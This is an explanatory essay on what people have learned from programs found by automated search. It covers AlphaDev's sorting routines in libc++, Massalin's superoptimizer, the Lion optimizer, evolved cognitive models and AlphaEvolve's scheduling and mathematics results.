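A C++ library has to work on many kinds of processor, so DeepMind could not just submit x86 instructions. The team had to work out what its routines did before rewriting them in C++, which a compiler translates for each processor. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Klauser, 2022) dates the change to 8 April 2022, fourteen months before the *Nature* paper appeared. According to LLVM's description of the change, the functions "have been generated using Reinforcement Learning".

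In the library, which programmers call libc++, the swap move is a function named `__partially_sorted_swap`. With shorter names and added comments, its main part looks like this:

```cpp
// y and z are already in order
bool r1 = z < x;
T tmp   = r1 ? z : x;    // smaller of x and z
z       = r1 ? x : z;    // larger of x and z
bool r2 = tmp < y;
x       = r2 ? x : y;    // smallest of all three: x or y, never z
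y       = r2 ? y : tmp;  // middle number
```

The expression `r ? a : b` means "a if r is true, otherwise b". The function that sorts three numbers now takes two lines, which put the second and third numbers in order and then call `__partially_sorted_swap` on all three. Programmers can tell from that name that the numbers must already be partly in order. LLVM's comment above the three-number function, "stable, 2-3 compares, 0-2 swaps", is less helpful because it leaves out the shortcut, and the branchless version always makes three comparisons.

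The team used a 43-instruction routine to sort five numbers, although AlphaDev had found one with 42. Mankowitz and colleagues say only that the longer one led to more efficient C++ code. The two assembly listings suggest why. The 43-instruction routine is a regular sorting network with nine comparisons, in which the swap move replaces a pair of steps in three places. A programmer can write it as three ordinary swaps and three calls to the same small function. The 42-instruction routine saves one more copy, but some of its shortcuts depend on values that earlier steps happen to leave in a register. When a programmer rewrites the routine in C++, the compiler chooses the registers again, so the extra saving may well disappear.

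The library's maintainers have since changed the code without DeepMind's search. In August 2024, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) proposed a tidier version. LLVM's change history shows that this version removed a set of separate function names for the branchless routines. It kept the swap move. This is modest evidence that programmers can work with the idea, though Nikolas Klauser knew DeepMind's original code well because he had reviewed it.

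The function now also returns true or false, and the three-number routine stores the result as `__swapped2`. In the notation above, the result is `!r1 || !r2`, which means "r1 and r2 are not both true". They can never both be true, because z would then be smaller than y, so the function always returns true, even for 1, 2, 3, where no number moves. This looks like a slip by someone who understood what the swap move does but overlooked one of its consequences. It doesn't affect the sorting, but other code that relies on the result to skip unnecessary work could end up doing that work.

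### Where the speed came from

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new library code was up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. The gain is much smaller for long lists because the short routines do only part of the work. The results in their supplement vary with the processor and the type of number. The table shows the change in running time, so a minus sign means that the new code is faster:

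| Processor | 5 numbers, 32-bit integers | 262,144 numbers, 32-bit integers | 262,144 numbers, 64-bit integers | 262,144 numbers, floating-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −71% | −1.0% | −1.3% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | −61% | −1.7% | −0.5% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | −70% | no clear change | −2.8% | −0.8% |

The researchers credit the improvement to both the swap move and the branchless code, but the results for four numbers suggest that most of it came from the branchless code. AlphaDev's routine for four numbers is no shorter than the human sorting network, yet the library's new four-number function is 58% to 70% faster for 32-bit integers than the old one, which had branches. People already knew how to write sorting networks without branches, so programmers could probably have gotten most of the speed-up by putting one in the library.

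How much AlphaDev's routines speed up a larger program also depends on what it sorts. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested the routines inside quicksort, a standard method for sorting long lists. With the routines for three to eight numbers, quicksort ran about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 numbers, and the gain shrank for longer lists. The routines for three to five numbers alone made almost no difference on random lists. On lists that were already sorted, quicksort ran up to about 1.5 times as fast.

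### Is 17 really the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. They had checked by brute force, going through roughly 10³² programs in just over three days using rules that eliminated many at once.

Neri (2023) gave two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, seven weeks after the AlphaDev paper appeared. One is a 14-instruction program with a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger with the third. If those two are in the wrong order, it swaps them and goes through the loop again. Because the loop repeats instructions, the program takes 20 steps to sort 3, 2, 1.

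Neri's other program has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes all three comparisons first and combines the results into a number from −4 to 3. It then uses this number to look up, in a table of 24 entries, where each of the three inputs should go. This method is completely different from AlphaDev's and needs instructions that don't appear in AlphaDev's routines. As printed, the program treats its inputs as unsigned numbers, so it would put negative numbers after positive ones. It is still a valid counterexample for unsigned numbers, one of the types DeepMind tested its library code on.

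Ullrich and Hack settled the question for the smaller set of instructions. They presume that AlphaDev's brute-force check allowed only `mov`, `cmp` and conditional moves, and under this restriction they confirmed that 17 is the minimum. Their method also builds programs one instruction at a time, but it has no neural network:

1. It keeps track of what the registers would contain for every possible order of the inputs.
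2. It drops a program if one of the numbers has disappeared from all the registers, because no later instruction could bring it back.
3. If two programs leave the same values in the registers for every input order, it keeps only one of them.
4. It gives priority to programs that have already brought many of the input orders into the same arrangement.

Ullrich and Hack assume that the numbers start and end in registers, so they count 11 instructions where AlphaDev's paper counts 17. This also makes the search much smaller, with about 10²⁰ possible programs for three numbers. They found 5,602 shortest routines. Many differ only in the order of their instructions or the choice of registers, and the full set uses only 23 combinations of instructions.

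They also proved, with a two-week search on a notebook computer, that AlphaDev could not have done better on four numbers with these instructions. No routine has fewer than 20 instructions, or 28 with loading and storing. The usual sorting network already has this length, so people had found a shortest routine before AlphaDev, though nobody had proved that it was the shortest possible. The minimum for five numbers is still unknown. Ullrich and Hack give it as about 33, or 43 in AlphaDev's way of counting, but AlphaDev's routine has 42.

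The new method was also far quicker to find a routine:

| Numbers to sort | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

The times come from different machines, but Ullrich and Hack used a laptop and DeepMind a large set of specialised chips, which makes the result more impressive. In these fast runs, Ullrich and Hack's search also discarded programs that made slow progress, which could in principle have eliminated the best ones. They had the advantage of knowing that routines shorter than the sorting network existed, which AlphaDev's designers did not know. Their rules also use a good deal of knowledge about sorting, whereas DeepMind could apply AlphaDev to other problems, such as VarInt.

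### Is the shorter routine faster?

Neri also wrote the three-step sorting network in ordinary C++. He doesn't claim the code is original, since others had very likely written it before. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, but it ran faster in all six of his tests. AlphaDev's routine took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long, depending on the compiler and processor.

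Ullrich and Hack got a different ranking when they timed routines for three numbers, both alone and as part of two methods for sorting longer lists. The times are in milliseconds:

| Routine | Alone | In quicksort | In merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest routine from their own search | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri's best | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Handwritten, with local variables | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
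| Handwritten, with if-statements | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |
| Slowest routine from their own search | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |

When tested alone, the handwritten version with local variables compiled to the ordinary 18-instruction network. It was about as fast as AlphaDev's routine and four times as fast as the version with if-statements, so avoiding branches greatly improved speed, but saving one copy made no visible difference. When the same handwritten version was used in merge sort, the compiler didn't use conditional moves, and the version lost its lead over AlphaDev's routine. This shows one advantage of writing the branchless form explicitly in a library.

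The slowest routine from the search takes almost twice as long as the fastest when each is run alone, though both have the same number of instructions. A processor can work on several instructions at once if they don't need each other's results, so the order of instructions and the choice of registers can affect speed more than adding or removing one instruction. AlphaDev's length reward could not distinguish between routines of equal length. AlphaDev found one of the better routines, but about 1,500 others in the test were faster when run alone.

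Routines can be faster still if they use instructions that work on several numbers at once. *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), from the company mimicry, claims further speed-ups of up to a factor of three with such routines. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, mimicry's routine for four numbers was the fastest when run alone, taking 8.8 milliseconds compared with 10.4 for AlphaDev's, but its routine for three numbers was slower than AlphaDev's. Inside quicksort, the two four-number routines were almost equally fast.

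### The same shortcut in other routines

None of these results contradicts the swap move, which is a fact about three numbers and remains true even if someone finds a shorter or faster routine. Ullrich and Hack's search found it independently. They print one of their 11-instruction routines and work out what its last few lines compute. The formulas are the same as AlphaDev's except for the names of the inputs. Both routines compute the smallest number as the minimum of one input and the smaller of the other two, without needing the larger.

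They then repeated the search with instructions that compute the minimum or maximum of two numbers. With these, a compare-and-swap takes only three instructions, so the network for three numbers needs nine, not counting loads and stores. The search found a routine with eight, and its last lines again use the swap move. For five numbers, it saved one instruction out of 27. The new routine for three numbers took 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 for the network. Part of that gain probably comes from a better order of instructions, since the new routine for four numbers was also faster than the network but no shorter.

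Ullrich and Hack add that ordinary compiler techniques for removing unnecessary copies can't find this saving. A compiler would have to prove that two expressions made of minimums and maximums are always equal, which a person can see at once from the condition B ≤ C. The proof is easy enough for a beginner, but programmers had thought the routine was finished until AlphaDev gave them a reason to look at its last three instructions. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed the library's small sorting functions in over a decade.

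## Which other programs found by search have taught people something?

People were learning from programs found by search long before 2023. Well-documented cases come from assembly programming, the training of neural networks and the psychology of learning. People edited the programs much more in some cases than in others, which affects how much of the lesson we can credit to the search.

### A sign function in four instructions

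Thirty-six years before AlphaDev, *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) described a much simpler search for short sequences of processor instructions. The user supplies a working routine and chooses which instructions the search may use. The superoptimizer then tries every sequence of those instructions, shortest first, until one does the same job as the original, so the first match is the shortest routine possible with those instructions.

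Massalin's first version used Boolean algebra to prove that two routines were equivalent. It tested about 40 candidates a second, which limited it to routines of three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, since nearly all wrong routines fail immediately. It tested 50,000 a second and could find routines of 12 instructions in several hours. Massalin checked the routines that passed by hand and had not yet found a wrong one.

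The best-known result is a routine for the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time used nine instructions. Massalin thought most assembly programmers would use eight and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found four, for Motorola's 68020 processor:

```
add   d0, d0    # double d0
subx  d1, d1    # d1 = d1 - d1 - carry, which is just -carry
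negx  d0        # d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx  d1, d1    # d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The input is in register d0, and the answer ends up in d1. The *carry* is a single bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction has to borrow. Doubling a negative number pushes its sign bit out of the register and into the carry. For 5, 0 and −3, the routine works like this:

| Instruction | Input 5 | Input 0 | Input −3 |
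|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −6, carry 1 |
| `subx` | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| `negx` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 5, carry 1 |
| `addx` | d1 = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | d1 = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | d1 = −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |

Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" but explained it in one paragraph. A reader can use that explanation to check inputs outside the range the search tested, which was −1,024 to 1,024. For example, the routine correctly returns −1 for the most negative 32-bit number. Doubling that number gives 0, but the carry is still 1 when `negx` runs, so the routine does not treat it as zero.

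Nobody had to edit this routine, because a shortest program has no useless instructions. People explained how it works and found ideas in it they could reuse. The first two instructions also appear in the superoptimizer's routine for absolute values. The routine for the smaller of two numbers, X and Y, uses the carry in a similar way. It computes X − Y, replaces the difference with 0 unless X is smaller, and adds Y. For 4 and 7 this gives −3 + 7 = 4, and for 7 and 4 it gives 0 + 4 = 4. Massalin said one of the most interesting results was a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together, and hoped to compile a list of such idioms.

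Another routine converts two decimal digits, stored in four bits each, into an ordinary binary number. In this format, 42 is stored as 4 × 16 + 2 = 66. The routine divides the 64 by 8 and subtracts the result three times, which gives 66 − 24 = 42. This encouraged Massalin to try the superoptimizer on four digits and then eight. The first six instructions of the eight-digit routine convert four pairs of digits at once, in the same way as the two-digit routine.

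### How the tricks spread

Massalin found that the superoptimizer worked best as an aid to assembly programmers. A person designed the program and kept its overall logic clear, while the search supplied short replacements for small pieces. Massalin used this method and another optimizing tool to write `printf`, the standard C function for printing formatted text, in only 500 bytes.

Compilers were another way to spread the tricks, since they can apply them for programmers who have never heard of them. In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992), Granlund and Kenner noted that hardly anyone had mentioned superoptimization since 1987. They combined a superoptimizer with a widely used compiler to avoid branches, which Massalin had already suggested could make code faster on some processors. Programmers could later use AlphaDev's routines without having heard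 of them, too.

Programmers also passed the tricks on to each other. Baker (1994), in *Massalin's Superoptimizer paper*, recommended the work to a newsgroup for compiler writers as "One of the neatest hacks of all time!" Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, and the blog post *Code Gems* (2009) give a three-instruction version of the sign function for Intel processors. It uses the same idea, but Intel processors have a single instruction that fills a second register with copies of the sign bit. These posts show that programmers still admired the trick two decades later, but not how many used it.

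In a 1997 newsgroup post, Randy Hyde objected that such searches take far too long and that the shortest program isn't always the fastest. Ullrich and Hack's timings of sorting routines later supported the second point.

### Lion: from 21 statements to six

The sign of a number is also central to Lion, a rule for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the *gradient* measures how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The standard one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients (the *momentum*) and one of their squares. It uses the second to scale each step.

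In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started a search from AdamW, written as a program of nine statements. In each round, the search copied a good program and inserted, deleted or changed one statement at random. It used no language model. The system scored each program by using it to train a small network, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and measuring how well the network performed. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The system detected that about 90% of them were equivalent to earlier ones and skipped testing them. For comparison, the team tried more than two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW.

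The score did not penalize long programs. Chen and colleagues allowed statements that had no effect because the search could change only one statement at a time and might need several changes to improve a program. Towards the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a program did nothing.

The raw program behind Lion has 21 statements, and eight of them have no effect on what it returns. One of these subtracts a variable from itself and stores the result under a name that the program never uses again. An automatic check found the useless statements, and after a little rearranging the program had 12 statements. The team then simplified it by hand:

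- They removed a step that limited the size of the gradient and another that took its arcsine, because the results were just as good without them.
- Three statements squared the momentum, took the square root and divided the momentum by the result. Together they compute its sign, so one statement was enough.
- The program returned two stored values for each weight but overwrote one of them before using it. The team therefore needed to keep only one.

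Six statements remained. With the last few combined, the rule is:

```
update   = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)
momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient
weight   = weight − rate × (update + decay × weight)
```

Here `rate` sets the size of the steps, and `decay` pulls large weights back towards zero. Suppose a weight has a momentum of 0.02 and a new gradient of −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.018 − 0.05 = −0.032, so the update is −1 and the weight rises by `rate`, apart from the decay. The new momentum is 0.0148, which is still positive. So a strong new gradient can reverse the direction of the current step without erasing the longer record of past gradients.

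Chen and colleagues also changed the program's constants when they edited it. The raw constants would give a momentum factor of about 0.998. The team rounded them to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is the 0.99 in the published rule. As a result, old gradients fade from Lion's momentum more than five times as fast as they did in the evolved program. People wrote much of the final version, as they did with the tidy description of the 512-vector cap set.

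### What people did with Lion

The simplified rule needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one extra number per weight instead of two. Training one image classifier took at least 16 chips with AdamW and eight with Lion. Lion also raised that classifier's accuracy on the ImageNet test from 75.5% to 77.4% when the team trained it from scratch. Google has used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search ads. Lion did not improve every model's results. In the team's largest language-model tests, for example, models trained with the two kinds of optimizer predicted text equally well throughout training.

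People had already designed optimizers that used only the sign of an update, including signSGD in 2018. Lion's new feature was to give the latest gradient more weight in the current step than in the stored momentum. When Chen and colleagues used the same average for both, accuracy fell by roughly one percentage point on two image classifiers. Their explanation for the sign itself is less complete. They suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. In support of this, they report that one classifier had a higher training error with Lion but did better on new images.

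The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) warns that the rule's sudden jump between −1 and 1 can prevent some models from settling during training. It describes a variant, RLion, that uses the smoother arctangent function. A separate search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates but kept some of Adam's scaling. The paper presents this as independent support for sign-based updates, although the search's training runs lasted only 500 steps.

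Researchers have been less eager to copy the search that found Lion. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion interpretable but leaves this type of search out of its experiments. A single run for Lion required testing about 30,000 programs. This would take far more computation in reinforcement learning, where each test usually requires a simulation.

### Models of how people and animals choose

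Psychologists study learning with tasks in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. They write small models of this learning, such as one that stores a value for each option and raises it after a good reward. Neural networks usually predict the choices better, but psychologists can't tell from them how the subject learns.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to write cognitive models as programs. Using data from humans, rats and fruit flies, they found programs that predicted choices better than the best hand-made model for each species. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed study as a preprint, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They used AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor,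 on five datasets, and write that earlier language-model searches had not matched neural networks on such data.

Each program receives the subject's last choice and reward, along with whatever it has stored from earlier rounds, and gives every option a probability. Its score is the average probability (a geometric mean) that it gave to the choices the subjects really made. The team evolved the programs on half of the subjects and reported results for the other half. The table shows the best-fitting programs' advantage in percentage points:

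| Subjects and task | Over the hand-made model | Over a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, four keys | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.5 | no significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Monkeys, three pictures | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The neural network did unusually badly on the monkey data, probably because there was less of it.

### Measuring how hard a program is to read

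The best-fitting programs had many comments and familiar variable names, but Kasenberg and colleagues found them repetitive and "overwhelmingly long". To measure complexity, the team used *Halstead effort*, an estimate of the mental work that a program requires. It depends on the operators (such as + and =) and the operands (variables and numbers):

```
volume     = total symbols × log2(different symbols)
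difficulty = (different operators / 2)
             × (total operands / different operands)
effort     = volume × difficulty
```

The usual learning rule, `q = q + a * (r - q)`, moves a stored value `q` part of the way towards the latest reward `r`. Not counting the brackets, it has four operators and five operands, three of them different, so its effort is about 84. The rule `q = r`, which replaces the old value with the latest reward, has an effort of about 2.4. The measure ignores comments and helpful names, and a reader who knows the learning rule will recognise it at a glance.

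On average, the best-fitting programs had 12.7 times the effort of the hand-made models. The team therefore ran a second search that rewarded simplicity, as long as a program kept a given share of the best program's improvement over the hand-made model. They judged the results themselves:

| Share of improvement kept | Effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How well the researchers understood the programs |
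|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 30% | often not fully |
| At least 75% | 14% | fully, with moderate effort |
| At least 50% | 10% | readily |

The simplest group's effort was about 59% of the hand-made models'. Even after simplification, 54 of the 58 evolved programs predicted choices significantly better than the hand-made models.

### What psychologists read in the programs

A language model rewrote the simplified programs to make them more readable, and an automatic test checked that they still behaved the same. The researchers then combined the main mechanisms for each dataset into a new program by hand, leaving out any that did not improve the fit.

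The researchers first thought the programs for the human data used the standard learning rule for the chosen option. When they automatically removed parts of the code, they found that replacing the old value with the latest reward worked just as well. The values of the other options drifted towards an average of recent rewards. Suppose someone wins 80 points with one key and then 60 with the same key. The 60 replaces the 80 as that key's value, but the 80 still raises the average towards which the other keys drift. The earlier win should therefore make the person more likely to switch keys, whereas under the standard rule it would make them more likely to stay.

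Kasenberg and colleagues tested this prediction with a new statistical analysis and found the pattern in the data. Two of the programs also suggested that a person's habit of repeating one choice disappears as soon as they choose something else, even after a long run of repeats, and the data supported that too.

Eight of the nine programs evolved to model the monkeys tracked a picture's novelty separately from its expected reward. Earlier models gave a new picture a bonus by raising its expected reward, so the appeal of novelty faded at the same rate as the monkey learned about the reward. Tracking the two separately better explained how strongly the monkeys preferred new pictures at first. The brain may also keep these signals apart, so neuroscientists could look for a separate novelty signal there.

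Researchers can reuse these ideas to design experiments, but the evidence that the ideas are true is weaker. The team found the predicted patterns in the same datasets it had used to evolve the programs, so the ideas still need tests in new experiments. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the programs as candidate hypotheses, with no guarantee that the brain works the same way.

### The failures are mostly missing

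The published cases show that people can learn from programs found by search, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because they are selected for success. A team that reads an evolved program and learns nothing from it has little reason to write a paper, and programmers don't pass on tricks they can't follow. The famous examples could look much the same whether half of searches gave people a new idea or only one in a hundred did.

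Researchers also select among the programs found within a project. Chen and colleagues found that in half of 50 runs, the programs soon began to do worse on larger training tasks while still improving on the small ones used to score them. The search also produced other optimizers, some close to known rules, and the team chose Lion partly because it was simple. Kasenberg and colleagues took most of their ideas from programs that a second search had simplified.

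Massalin did report a failure to find a trick for division comparable to the many short ways the superoptimizer found to multiply by a constant. Its division programs just multiplied by the reciprocal. Massalin took this to confirm that division is inherently slow on the processors involved. That inference is reasonable for a search that tries every short program, but an evolutionary search can find nothing even when a good program exists.

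## Do the programs stay readable when the search may write longer ones?

FunSearch's programs were short partly because the search could write only one function. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite whole files. It has produced both a scheduling rule that an engineer can read in a minute and long search programs that the mathematicians using them found hard to interpret.

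### From one function to whole files

AlphaEvolve works in the same basic way as FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function | a whole file |
| Length | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Language models | small; larger ones didn't help | the strongest available |
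| Samples needed | millions | thousands |
| Prompt | earlier programs | also scores, instructions and background material |
| Goals | one score | several scores at once |

The length given for FunSearch is a little low, since the function behind the 512-vector cap set has just over thirty lines.

Users mark the parts of a file that may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton. The models, at that time Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, usually propose changes as *diffs*. A diff contains a passage from the current program and its replacement. This lets a model change one part of a long program without writing out the rest, but it also makes it easy to keep adding code without tidying up what is already there.

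AlphaEvolve can pursue several goals at once, so users can make simplicity one of them. Novikov and colleagues suggest an optional step in which a separate language model grades each program for simplicity. AlphaEvolve's database, like FunSearch's, keeps a varied set of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features the database can use to measure variety. Keeping programs of different lengths preserves some short ones but doesn't favour them over long ones.

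AlphaEvolve's best-known result shows how much a program can grow. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The search began with a standard optimization program, and the changes that Novikov and colleagues print make it 150 lines longer. The new code adds random noise in several places, limits the size of the numbers in a repeating cycle, and penalizes entries that are not whole or half numbers. Most of these steps have a comment explaining their purpose, so a specialist could follow them. But the program only describes how to search for a multiplication procedure, so understanding every line would not explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

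### A scheduling rule in a few lines

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, it can't accept more jobs, and the idle processors are *stranded*. The problem is a form of online bin packing in which every item has two sizes. AlphaEvolve found this function, which gives each machine a priority for the next job:

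```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

The variable names are misleading. "Residual" suggests what would be left over, but the two variables are the shares of the machine's free processing power and free memory that the job would use. If we call these shares *c* and *m*, the score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m). Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory:

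| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after the job starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 48 GB |

The third machine has the highest score. The two ratios add up to 2 if the shares are equal and to more if they aren't, so the rule favours machines whose free cores and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. This avoids cases like the first row, where 48 gigabytes would be left with only one core to use them. Among equally well-matched machines, the rule picks the emptiest. But a machine where one share is more than about 3.7 times the other always scores lower than a perfectly matched one, even if the job would fill the matched one completely.

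The function is therefore readable and predictable, and its main idea, matching the job's proportions to those of the free space, makes sense without the code. Readers can't tell from the code why emptier machines are better or why all four terms have the same weight. The reasons presumably lie in Google's workloads, which the search used to score the candidates.

An early version of AlphaEvolve developed the function from the rule Google was already using, and a simulator tested each candidate on past workloads. After a further test on recent data the search had not used, Google introduced the function in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The function had been in production for more than a year by the time of the public announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

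The team chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the choices. Novikov and colleagues write that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This is good evidence that engineers value readable programs, but because the code also performed better, we can't tell how much performance Google would have given up for readability. But Google does not rule out learned models in this system. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes how engineers compiled a machine-learning model directly into the Borg scheduler, partly so they could test and release it like any other code.

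AlphaEvolve's ability to write long programs contributed little to this success. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the evolved function only ranks them, so even a bad function gives a valid assignment. FunSearch's bin-packing skeleton worked much the same way.

### Programs that search and programs that build

Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They used it in two ways that produce very different kinds of code.

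In *search mode*, each evolved program is itself a search procedure. It receives the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better one. This makes good use of an expensive language model, because one new program can try millions of objects. The final object often comes from a chain of programs, in which early ones make large improvements and later ones make fine adjustments. This mode produced the programs that Georgiev and colleagues found hard to interpret, and they used it when they didn't need to understand the code. Even so, one object found this way, for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, led Tao to write a separate paper.

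In *generalizer mode*, the program has to build an object for any size *n*, and its score is an average over many sizes, so it needs a rule that works across sizes, not one stored answer. The team hoped that AlphaEvolve would find a pattern in the best small examples and extend it. When they wanted interpretable programs that worked for many sizes, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve only the solutions for small *n*.

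The team tried both modes on the problem of sliding *n* thin triangles, each with a different slant, along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. Uri Keich had described a good arrangement that uses the binary digits of each triangle's number. In search mode, AlphaEvolve found better ones within 5 to 10 steps, but most of its arrangements looked irregular. The team then asked for short, human-readable algorithms that work for every *n*. The first ones did worse than Keich's for large *n*, and AlphaEvolve did better only after the prompt suggested his construction as a starting point.

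The new programs used binary digits much as Keich's did but also worked when *n* was not a power of two. Their results were noticeably worse when *n* was just above a power of two. When the researchers drew the arrangements, they saw that the program had placed the extra triangle far from the others, and they asked AlphaEvolve to fix this. The program's design was regular, but much of it came from Keich, so it was easier to understand than a completely new design would have been.

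### From an evolved construction to a human proof

The generalizer mode also led to a new theorem about *Nikodym sets*. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be.

On the three-by-three grid used earlier for cap sets, the left column and the bottom row together form a Nikodym set of five points. For example, the point 11 lies on a diagonal with 02 and 20, both in the set. Four points are too few because they form only six pairs, and each pair works for only one of the nine points.

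The general problem allows *q* values for each coordinate instead of three. If *q* is a prime number, the arithmetic is simply modulo *q*. A three-dimensional space then has q³ points, and the aim is to remove as many as possible. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, describes how the work went from code to proof:

1. AlphaEvolve removed eight surfaces. Each consists of the points (x, y, xⁱy) with x and y not zero, where *i* is a whole number from −4 to 4 other than 0. A surface has about q² points, so this removes about 8q² points.
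2. The researchers gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning. It allowed more surfaces for larger *q* and argued that one could remove about 2q² log q points, where log is the natural logarithm. Its output conceded that the argument was not rigorous.
3. People who read the argument noticed that removing points at random works just as well. Suppose we remove each point with a probability slightly below (2 log q)/q. A given line through a point then keeps all its other points with a probability slightly above 1/q². There are about q² lines through each point, so for large *q* at least one of them almost certainly survives.
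4. Deep Think's analysis also suggested how to do better. A line misses a typical surface about as often as a polynomial of the same degree has no solution. For high degrees this is about 37% of the time, but for quadratic surfaces it is 50%. People saw that removing only quadratic surfaces should therefore leave more lines intact, so they could remove about 2.89q² log q points.
5. Deep Think found a flaw in this plan. If a line passes through a point on a quadratic surface, it usually meets the surface a second time, so the removed points rarely have a suitable line. Tao dealt with this by putting some random points back and repairing the few remaining failures separately.

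Tao then proved that one can remove about 2.44q² log q points when *q* is odd. This beats random removal and, for large primes, every earlier construction. The figure of 2.89 remains a conjecture.

Tao wrote the final proof himself, and the changes in the last step did not come from any AI system. The proof uses the idea of removing whole surfaces instead of scattered points, so that idea meets the standard for being reusable. It doesn't use AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces or explain why the search chose them. A model did much of the early reading here, but its explanation was incomplete, and people chose which part of it to pursue.

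The team also applied this approach in two dimensions. If *q* is a perfect square, there are Nikodym sets with about q² − q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve found sets of that size only after its prompt included the fact that they exist. Deep Think then verified the construction, and Tao wrote a proof. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer later pointed out that it was a special case of a known construction, so understanding the program well enough to prove that it works had not shown whether its idea was new.

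### When a model reads the program first

*Kakeya sets* are a related problem. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and again the aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

```
p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8
```

For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points.

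AlphaEvolve produced so many promising constructions that checking them by hand would have been tedious. The researchers therefore used Deep Think to derive formulas for the sizes of the sets from the programs, and compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, they also used AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, to turn Deep Think's proof into a form that a computer can check completely. Such a proof makes it almost certain that the result is correct, even if no one understands the construction.

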